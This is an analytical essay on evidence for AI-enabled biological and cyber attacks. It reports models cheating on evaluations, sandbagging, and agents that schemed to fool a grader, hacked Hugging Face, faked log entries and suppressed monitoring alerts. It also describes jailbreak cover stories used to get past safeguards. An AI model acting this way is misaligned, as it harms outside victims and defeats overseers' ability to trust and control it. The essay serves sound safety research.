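The rate of successful attacks is roughly the number of people who try each year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The absence of an attack is evidence only about this rate, not about either factor alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five people try every year and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of success. The rate is then 0.02 attacks a year, the same as if one person tried every 50 years and was certain to succeed. We need other evidence to tell which situation is closer to the real one.

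**Few people attempt biological attacks.** American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A researcher at Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Righetti assumes that in a given year about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 per million other science graduates and 0.01 per million people in the rest of the population. These rates are largely judgment because there are so few cases, and he does not treat them as fixed. He assumes that AI help would double the share of people without biology doctorates who try.

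The best evidence about organised groups comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who studied the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. *The handler was the app*, a newsletter post by dexteringram, reports that she drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes her as finding that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". But some of the former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. Intent to use such weapons is therefore rare in these groups, but not absent.

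**The physical work is too hard.** Lack of intent can't explain the failures of groups that did try. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money to make nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. A better method of release could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, according to Transformer. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, based on the history of state weapons programmes and terrorist plots, that handling living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them. Organisms change and behave unpredictably, so people learn to handle them only through long trial and error. If it were simple, they reason, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it.

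History can't show whether an AI system could replace that long apprenticeship, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models in general.

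On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI grew less convinced of the AI's value as the weeks passed.

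So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

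Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, assumes in his higher estimate that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of graduates who can make a virus. On the trial's main measure, the data are compatible with a success rate with AI of up to 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6 per cent. That would be about 17 per cent, nearly eleven points higher. The trial therefore makes his scenario unlikely for models from mid-2025 but can't quite exclude it. Making a virus is also harder than the trial's simplified tasks.

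The trial is still the best evidence that physical work was the bottleneck. More than nine in ten people failed in both groups, although they had the laboratory, equipment and materials they needed. A real attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention and then join the steps into one process, but could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

**The models add little.** The trial also supports this explanation for the laboratory stage, but only for models that are now more than a year old. No one has published a trial of 2026 models with novices in a real laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small test in which novices planned how to make a virus with help from either Reflection's model or a rival one. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the evidence for this is weak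 because the sample was small and had one large outlier. The participants also did no laboratory work.

AI clearly helps with tasks done entirely at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. This explanation is therefore weaker for tasks that involve less lab work.

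Safeguards may help explain the absence of an attack, but they do not reliably block harmful requests. They did not cause the failures in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models with their safety classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) switched off. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Tech Against Terrorism put more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and that 32 per cent of the requests drew usable information. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, got plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from four leading chatbots in under 12 hours, after each had first refused. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*, the companies say they have since improved their safeguards. Both tests concerned terrorism in general,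 and companies have stricter safeguards for biology.

Anthropic's five cases of possible biological misuse show the effect of the stricter safeguards. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. The classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic describes as mostly clerical. In another, Anthropic blocked a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application came through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the reseller returned within days and began using a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

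The classifiers let the other three cases through. Opus 5 drafted a full grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour, and two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. Anthropic built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and such work could as easily lead to medicines. All five cases involve working scientists, some with state support. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. The cases matter to the argument from absence because they show that some people with laboratories and skill already use AI in work on dangerous organisms, and that when one model blocks them, they switch to another.

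**Police may be stopping plots early.** OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in a single quarter, according to HeadTopics. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis by a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, opens with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack with the help of AI. This system failed in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had seen the account but judged that the planning was not credible and imminent enough to report. Righetti assumes that the authorities would catch or stop a third to two-thirds of the people able to make a virus. Even if they stopped two-thirds, attacks would still occur at a third of the rate, so early arrests can't fully explain the absence of a mass-casualty attack. Governments may also know of plots they have not made public.

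The best-supported explanations for the absence of a mass-casualty AI attack are that few people want to carry one out and that the laboratory work is difficult. These explanations reinforce each other, because the few people who want to cause an epidemic rarely have the ability to do it. Safeguards are unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the period without an attack came before the strictest ones, and an attacker could always have used an open-weight model instead.

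### What if the attacker were the AI?

If there has been no mass-casualty AI attack because few people want to carry one out, that absence gives no reassurance about an AI system with aims of its own. Righetti's figure of 0.3 in a million applies to biologists, not AI models. In the invented example, the attacker tries only once in 50 years but always succeeds, so a misaligned system with the same abilities would need only one attempt.

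An autonomous AI might not want to cause mass casualties. An epidemic would threaten its survival while it depended on people to run power stations and data centres. But these are arguments about the AI's motives, and the restraint of human biologists is not evidence for or against them.

Safeguards would only partly restrain an AI acting on its own. Refusals are responses to other people's requests, so they would not apply to a dangerous plan that a model drew up unasked. A classifier could catch such a plan because it screens text no matter who wanted it written, but only if the developer also runs it on its internal agents. Police methods would still work to some extent, since a system that ordered materials or recruited helpers would leave traces, but the prospect of prison could not deter it.

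The difficulty of laboratory work is reassuring, because an AI system without hands needs people or robots to do it. The trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly direct evidence about people. If a misaligned system in mid-2025 had relied on novices like those in the trial, about 95 in 100 would have failed. But a system pursuing the result could do better than the trial's chatbots, which only answered questions. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, whereas a system in charge could require pictures and check every step.

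An AI system could also look for experts. Anthropic compares its cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The pox virus application suggests how an AI system might come to direct scientists in a similar way. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the fallback plans for a laboratory that already had high-containment facilities. A customer asked for all of it, and nothing suggests that Claude steered the research. But scientists who take their plans from a model could carry out a harmful one without knowing its purpose, although they would also be the people best placed to notice that something was wrong.

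Robots would remove that risk. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and getting round the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three experiments, code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, ran on a real robot and assembled DNA correctly. This was one step of a long process, and people had set up the robot. Transformer reported in early 2026 that customers could already direct robots in remote "cloud" laboratories, but that much biological engineering still had too many complex steps to automate fully.

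How long this reassurance lasts therefore depends partly on robotics and on the companies that sell laboratory services and DNA. These companies can check who their customers are and what they order, whether the customer is a person or a program. When Transformer's article appeared, no American law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

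## Which is better evidence, real misuse or laboratory tests?

Almost all the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from tests, because there has been no such attack to study. Hacking has produced both test scores and case files, so it is possible to compare them. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question of whether people will misuse an AI system in a particular way into three smaller ones:

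- Plausibility: can the system do it at all, even once?
- Performance: how well and how cheaply does it do it, compared with other methods?
- Observed use: do people use it for this in practice?

Testers can answer the questions about plausibility and performance before a developer releases a model. Answering the question about use requires real cases, because use depends on criminals' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. The table compares the two sources on five points.

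| | Laboratory tests | Misuse cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The newest, sometimes before release | Usually a model already on sale |
| How hard someone pushed it | As hard as the testers' skill and budget allow, often without refusals | As hard as the criminal's skill allows, often through a jailbreak or cover story |
| Defences it faced | Few or none | Whatever the victim had, which was often little |
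| Who reports | Testers, sometimes with the developer's approval | The company that sells the model, or one that sells protection |
| What goes unseen | Abilities the testers failed to draw out | Attacks nobody detected |

### A 32-step attack on a practice network

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for attackers to break into. One imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

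Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably a model can do this. The two versions together succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer version would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The two results alone are therefore weak evidence of progress between April and May.

Small differences in skill matter a lot over 32 steps, as they did in the invented 20-step break-in. If the steps were independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3 per cent of the time to finish all 32 in 30 per cent of its attempts, and 98.4 per cent of the time to finish in 60 per cent. If a real network's defences lowered the reliability of each step from 98.4 to 93 per cent, the chance of finishing would fall from 60 to about 10 per cent.

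The range has no such defences. Nobody watches the network, no security software interferes, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure there is a route to the end, which a real network may not have. A score on the range probably overstates what the model could do against a bank with its own security team. It may be a fair guide to neglected networks, such as those that attackers using the free program Cairn entered with default passwords. It does not show whether a model could stay hidden.

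### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR, which assessed AI agents inside four companies, is best known for a chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving software tasks to people and models and fitting a curve to the results. The method stops working well once a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few remain that show the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR could only place between 5 and 66 hours.

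In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

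Testers therefore face a trade-off. A computer can mark a coding task instantly, but developers can use such tasks to train models by reinforcement learning, so high scores on them may be a poor guide to other work. Tasks that need judgment are closer to real work, but people have to mark them, which is slower and less consistent. METR also had to estimate how long people would take to do its new, very long tasks, and a wrong estimate would change the result.

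Some models also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 50 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if the testers discard those tasks. The test was meant to measure ability, but the cheating is evidence about propensity, though METR cautions that the instructions in the scaffolding can also affect how often a model cheats.

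Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart shows almost nothing about how soon AI will replace human workers. He cites differences METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones: a program marks the answers, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. His conclusion is too sweeping, since models complete longer tasks each year and have clearly gained some ability. But the differences he lists matter a great deal for hacking, where the defender is another agent and a mistake can end the attack.

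### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An invented company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files might be enough to reveal the test. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The finding comes from OpenAI's system card, its report on its tests of the model, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

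Evaluation awareness can badly distort a test of propensity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model takes a harmful step in 2 per cent of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real situations for tests. The harmful step then appears in 0.2 per cent of tests and 1.9 per cent of real situations, so the testers underestimate its rate almost tenfold.

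A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biological tests, and thezvi worries that it may have held back. An ordinary dip is at least as likely, because scores vary from run to run and a developer can make a model worse at one thing while improving another. Evaluation awareness doesn't prove sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best.

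Testers can check for sandbagging by training the model on the dangerous task. Goldstein and Sastry point out that if a model still can't do a task after such training, it probably can't do it by default. But they warn that nobody knows when testers have tried hard enough. One study they cite improved a model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" to the request.

A real intrusion avoids some of these problems. A model can hide an ability, but it can't fake one if the victim confirms the break-in. A successful attack is therefore firm evidence of ability, even if the model treated the job as a test or behaves differently when observed.

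The absence of an attack is less reliable evidence, for two reasons. First, a model may treat a real attack as an exercise. The Chinese group GTG-1002 told Claude that it was helping with authorised security testing, and a badly run company network may look much like a practice range. Second, a model hiding its skill from its developer would also have to hide it from criminals using the developer's service, because the developer can read what they do there. It would not have to do so if a criminal ran an open-weight copy on his own computers, but a model could not always tell which situation it was in.

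### What 832 banned accounts show

Most published reports of misuse describe one attacker. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) instead studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found 13,873 uses of 482 techniques.

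Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so that incomplete cases would still stand out. For example, an inexperienced user who accidentally makes a self-spreading attack program gets a substantial score despite having no bad intent, as does someone who has written working malware but has no known victim. The score therefore ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, not by how likely an attack is to succeed.

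Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, had grown about 2.5-fold in six months. That seems a lot, but detection could also have affected the scores, which draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

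The study is better evidence of what criminals wanted from Claude. Sixty-nine per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. A criminal's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is perfect), which suggests that people with little skill could also get dangerous help.

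The study can't show how much of each attack Claude carried out alone, because the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for an AI system that directs an attack. A count of techniques therefore misses what made GTG-1002 stand out, which was that an agent linked the stages of the attack.

### Who gets caught, and who reports it

Anthropic could study only the accounts it caught. Suppose, for illustration, that half of attackers are noisy and half are quiet, and that the company catches 50 per cent of the noisy ones but only 5 per cent of the quiet ones. Quiet attackers would then make up about 9 per cent of its cases. This bias is especially unhelpful for judging autonomous AI, because a misaligned system would need to be quiet.

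Guru and colleagues also studied only 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail to identify techniques. They report that the number of criminals using AI is growing, but a sample selected this way can't establish that.

AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers only notable cases. In the 832-account study, few criminals used Claude at all for work deep inside a network. The two cover different periods, and the models improved in between, but much of the difference probably comes from the report's selection of notable cases. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions this selection in the article but not in the headline.

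The companies that report misuse also have financial interests that could affect what they report. An AI company may want to look vigilant and make its model seem powerful, but it has reason to play down the harm its product did. A security company profits when customers fear attacks. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in its September report, which accuses seven Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. The reports can still be accurate, but these interests make confirmation from victims or outside researchers especially valuable.

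Laboratory tests have similar problems. Goldstein and Sastry note that employees who test their own company's model may have an incentive to underplay its risks, and that outside testers often have to sign confidentiality agreements. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence, though outsiders can't check that evidence. Reports on misuse rarely disclose even how much is missing, because companies don't list the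 cases they left out.

### How far crime trails the newest models

The hackers Anthropic had caught by August 2026 were using its weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. Mythos Preview had first finished the British institute's 32-step range at least four months earlier.

This gap has several causes, and criminals' slowness to adopt new tools is only one of them. Anthropic also studied the hacking ability of its most capable model before releasing it to the public, and it says that safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do for attackers. If slow adoption were the only cause, criminals' attacks would catch up with the test scores within months, but if the safeguards are responsible, they might not catch up until another company releases an equally strong model with weaker safeguards.

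The published evidence is even older. Guru and colleagues published their study in June 2026, more than eight months after the midpoint of the period it covered. Tests have less of this delay, and some cover models that criminals can't use at all, as METR's assessment inside four AI companies did.

The delay before criminals get hold of a new model matters more for misalignment than for crime. A misaligned system inside an AI company might be running on a model that the public will not see for months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any involvement from criminals, so that incident did not depend on criminals having access to the models.

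### Where tests and real cases disagree

On the practice range, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Cairn attackers succeeded in roughly 1 in 10, according to the security company NorForge. The Cairn operators probably used weaker models, and many of their targets may have had no weakness an agent could find. But they could choose targets from the whole internet, so even a low success rate gave them many victims. The total number of victims can't be predicted from a score on one network, because it also depends on how many networks criminals try.

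The gap between test results and real misuse is wider for persuasion. AI beat champion debaters in experiments, but most of the exposed propaganda campaigns reached few people. In biology, novices with AI did much better than those without it on written tasks, but not measurably better at the main laboratory tasks, which were closer to the real work.

AI research offers a cleaner comparison, because companies can record how their own agents perform at ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. On real work, this was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

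Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the estimates would still be three to four times too long.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. An average over all tasks would be a poor guide to any one of them, and the same is probably true of the separate jobs in a cyberattack.

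In each of these disagreements, the test showed more ability than people got from AI in practice, as one would expect when testers remove obstacles. But a test can also miss an ability entirely, so a poor score is not an upper limit. Successful tests and confirmed crimes both set a lower bound on what AI can do. The bound from tests is usually higher, because testers have newer models and face fewer safeguards, but it holds only for conditions like those of the test. The bound from confirmed crimes already reflects real networks and whatever defences the victims had.

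Records of misuse predict the harm that criminals will do in the next few months better than laboratory tests do, because they reflect what criminals want, what they can get and how well their victims defend themselves. They would predict much less well after the release of a stronger model, or for an AI system whose aims differ from those of criminals. Developers who want to know what a misaligned system could do should therefore give more weight to tests of their newest models, preferably on networks where somebody is trying to catch the attacker.

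## Where does misuse end and autonomous AI risk begin?

In July 2026 one of these tests turned into a real attack. OpenAI had set agents to attack practice software, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No criminal was involved. But people had built the agents, set them a hacking task and switched off some of their safeguards. Three questions help to place such a case:

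- Who wanted the harm? It may be the user, the developer or no person at all. For this purpose an agent "wanted" a harm if it worked towards it without anyone asking, whether or not it feels anything.
- Who chose the target? A person may name it exactly, describe a type, or leave the choice to the agent.
- Who could have stopped it? A person could have stopped it only if they had both a way to know about it and the means to halt it.

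When a criminal types each command, the same person wants the harm, picks the victim and chooses the method. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 worked much like this inside its victims' networks. The operator who used the free program Cairn against online shops gave his agents a goal and let them pursue it, so he wanted the harm but chose only part of the method. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack on Hugging Face or picked it as the victim.

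| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Who chose the target? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 inside a victim's network | The operators | The operators | The operators, at every step |
| Cairn attacks on shops | The operator | The operator named the sites, and the agents picked the weak points | The operator, if he looked, and the victims |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No person | The agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

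Only the first question separates misuse from misalignment. The other two measure how much an agent does without people, and an agent can do a lot on its own while still doing what a criminal wants. A closely supervised agent can also be misaligned. For example, an AI office assistant that deletes a colleague's files to make its own work look finished is misaligned even if its user is watching and can stop it at once.

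### What happened at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' records. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

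The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent attacks a program through one specified flaw and retrieves a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test in parallel from 7 July, and each was supposed to work alone.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could leave notes on the internal service they downloaded software from, and on 8 July one of them started a message board there. Another agent that came across it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July. They formed teams, and one agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments.

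Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the grader would check how they obtained the flag. They looked for a way to fool the grader, and some turned to Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and roughly 700 joined the attack. By early on 12 July they had reached private code and database records. Around that time many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

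The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were guarding against. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Hugging Face's investigators instead believe that the agents were after the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators worked from about 17,600 recovered actions, whereas Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote while planning. Many of those agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which makes the theory about the grader more convincing.

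The METR account has weaknesses too. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flagged in the text. A commenter on the forum copy of the report objected to these terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators get.

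### Other agents that left their tests

The news led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it found three incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu. The review covered 141,006 runs, or about 47,000 per incident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

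These cases may belong in a different category from the one at Hugging Face, where the agents had the information that they were doing harm. If a faulty set-up led a model to treat a real company as part of the exercise, the model lacked that information and made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 of its own runs. If each happened in a separate run, that is 16 per cent of runs, more than 7,000 times Anthropic's rate. The two counts can't be compared directly, because an agent can take an unsanctioned step without breaking into anything. An estimate of propensity therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator decides to count.

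Agents have also turned up on government websites, including a Medicare portal. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint against OpenAI cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, which distributes code. Requesting a public page does no harm, but getting past a login may do a lot, so finding an agent on such a site is weak evidence about how far it would go. It is better evidence that the developer's barriers between its tests and the internet did not work.

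### What the agents did when nobody asked

The crimes in earlier sections were mostly evidence about AI's abilities, because a person set the goal. The July attack is also evidence about ability. Agents found their own target, broke into a machine rented by another company's customer and used it as a base, and checked one another's results. Human operators did these jobs in many of the criminal cases.

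It is also evidence about propensity, since the agents had a choice and nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the others on the board. At least one agent declined. Wijk and colleagues describe how it worked out that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious in its reasoning and stayed out entirely.

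The strength of the tendency depends on which agents one counts. The agents that joined the attack included over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and about 58 per cent of all 1,200 that used the board during those days. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those that joined were 3.5 per cent or less of the total. This last figure is a misleading measure of restraint, because most agents never found the board and so had no choice to make. The first may exaggerate the tendency, because agents that had spent hours on a board devoted to cheating were not typical.

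The 700 participants are better compared to a single crowd that turned violent than counted as 700 separate pieces of evidence. They were copies of two models, they read the same messages, and the number joining rose sharply once one agent had shown that the attack worked. One such event shows that these models will sometimes attack an outsider without instructions, but not how often they would do so under other conditions.

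About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not plan to release. Researchers had not deliberately trained it to misbehave. OpenAI removed some details of its training from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how much it resembles the models that customers use. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the attackers, so the behavior was not confined to the research model, though OpenAI had turned off the program that normally blocks Sol's hacking.

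### Were the agents only overshooting a task?

Sceptics can say that the incident was still a human project. People told the agents to hack, rewarded them for getting the flag, and gave many of them a task they could not complete honestly. Everything the agents did afterwards was in pursuit of the score. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to sometimes collaborate with other agents, so they may have read the messages on the board as instructions. On this view, the agents had no aim of their own, and the incident resembles a sales team cheating to meet an impossible quota.

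The investigators found no sign of a long-term plan. The agents researched how to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked entries. But the faked entries the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were always trying to fool the automatic grader, never a person. The agents also showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, which openly described their plans. A deceptively aligned system would have had to hide those plans first, and it would probably have avoided such a noisy attack. The incident therefore gives little reason to think that the models had a secret goal of that kind.

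If the objection means that the agents were not misaligned, it fails. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed that rule at length and went to great trouble to get around it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* says flatly that the attack demonstrates misalignment. On the definition used here it does, because although the agents had the ordinary aim of passing the test, neither OpenAI nor anyone else intended them to do so by breaking into another company.

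Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as an attempt to finish an assigned task. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Several set scripts to send information about the grader back to the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit. Other agents recruited them and pressured them to do this. The agents had shifted from their own tasks to a shared project that no person had set. Training in collaboration may explain the shift, but if so, it produced behaviour its designers had not asked for.

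Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that the objection and the reply are both partly right. It argues that training on tasks such as coding and hacking gives a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that helped it succeed before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. An agent with such goals can be dangerous without any strange ambition. At OpenAI, agents trying to get a passing score sought internet access, credentials and administrator rights, all of which would be useful for almost any other goal as well. This is modest evidence for instrumental convergence, of a kind that criminal misuse could not provide. It supports only the milder claim that agents gather access when it helps with a task, and does not show an agent seeking power over people.

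METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that the July attack was not just an accident of one badly designed test. A version from June 2026, before the attack, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests of models' abilities and 24 from published sources, and two came anonymously from companies. It believes most of the published cases happened in real use. It left out any test designed to provoke misbehaviour. An AI model scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

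Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. So agents can overstep even when no one has told them to hack. But the catalogue can't show how common this is. METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats in its own tests, and 21 of the public cases come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

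Later evidence has weakened one reassuring finding in the catalogue. In June METR knew of no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring would have caught every case. The faked entries of July did not quite overturn this, because the setup left visible traces. But according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

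The investigators agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training, so both remain unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full inquiries, which it thinks could take weeks or months, to cover both questions. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

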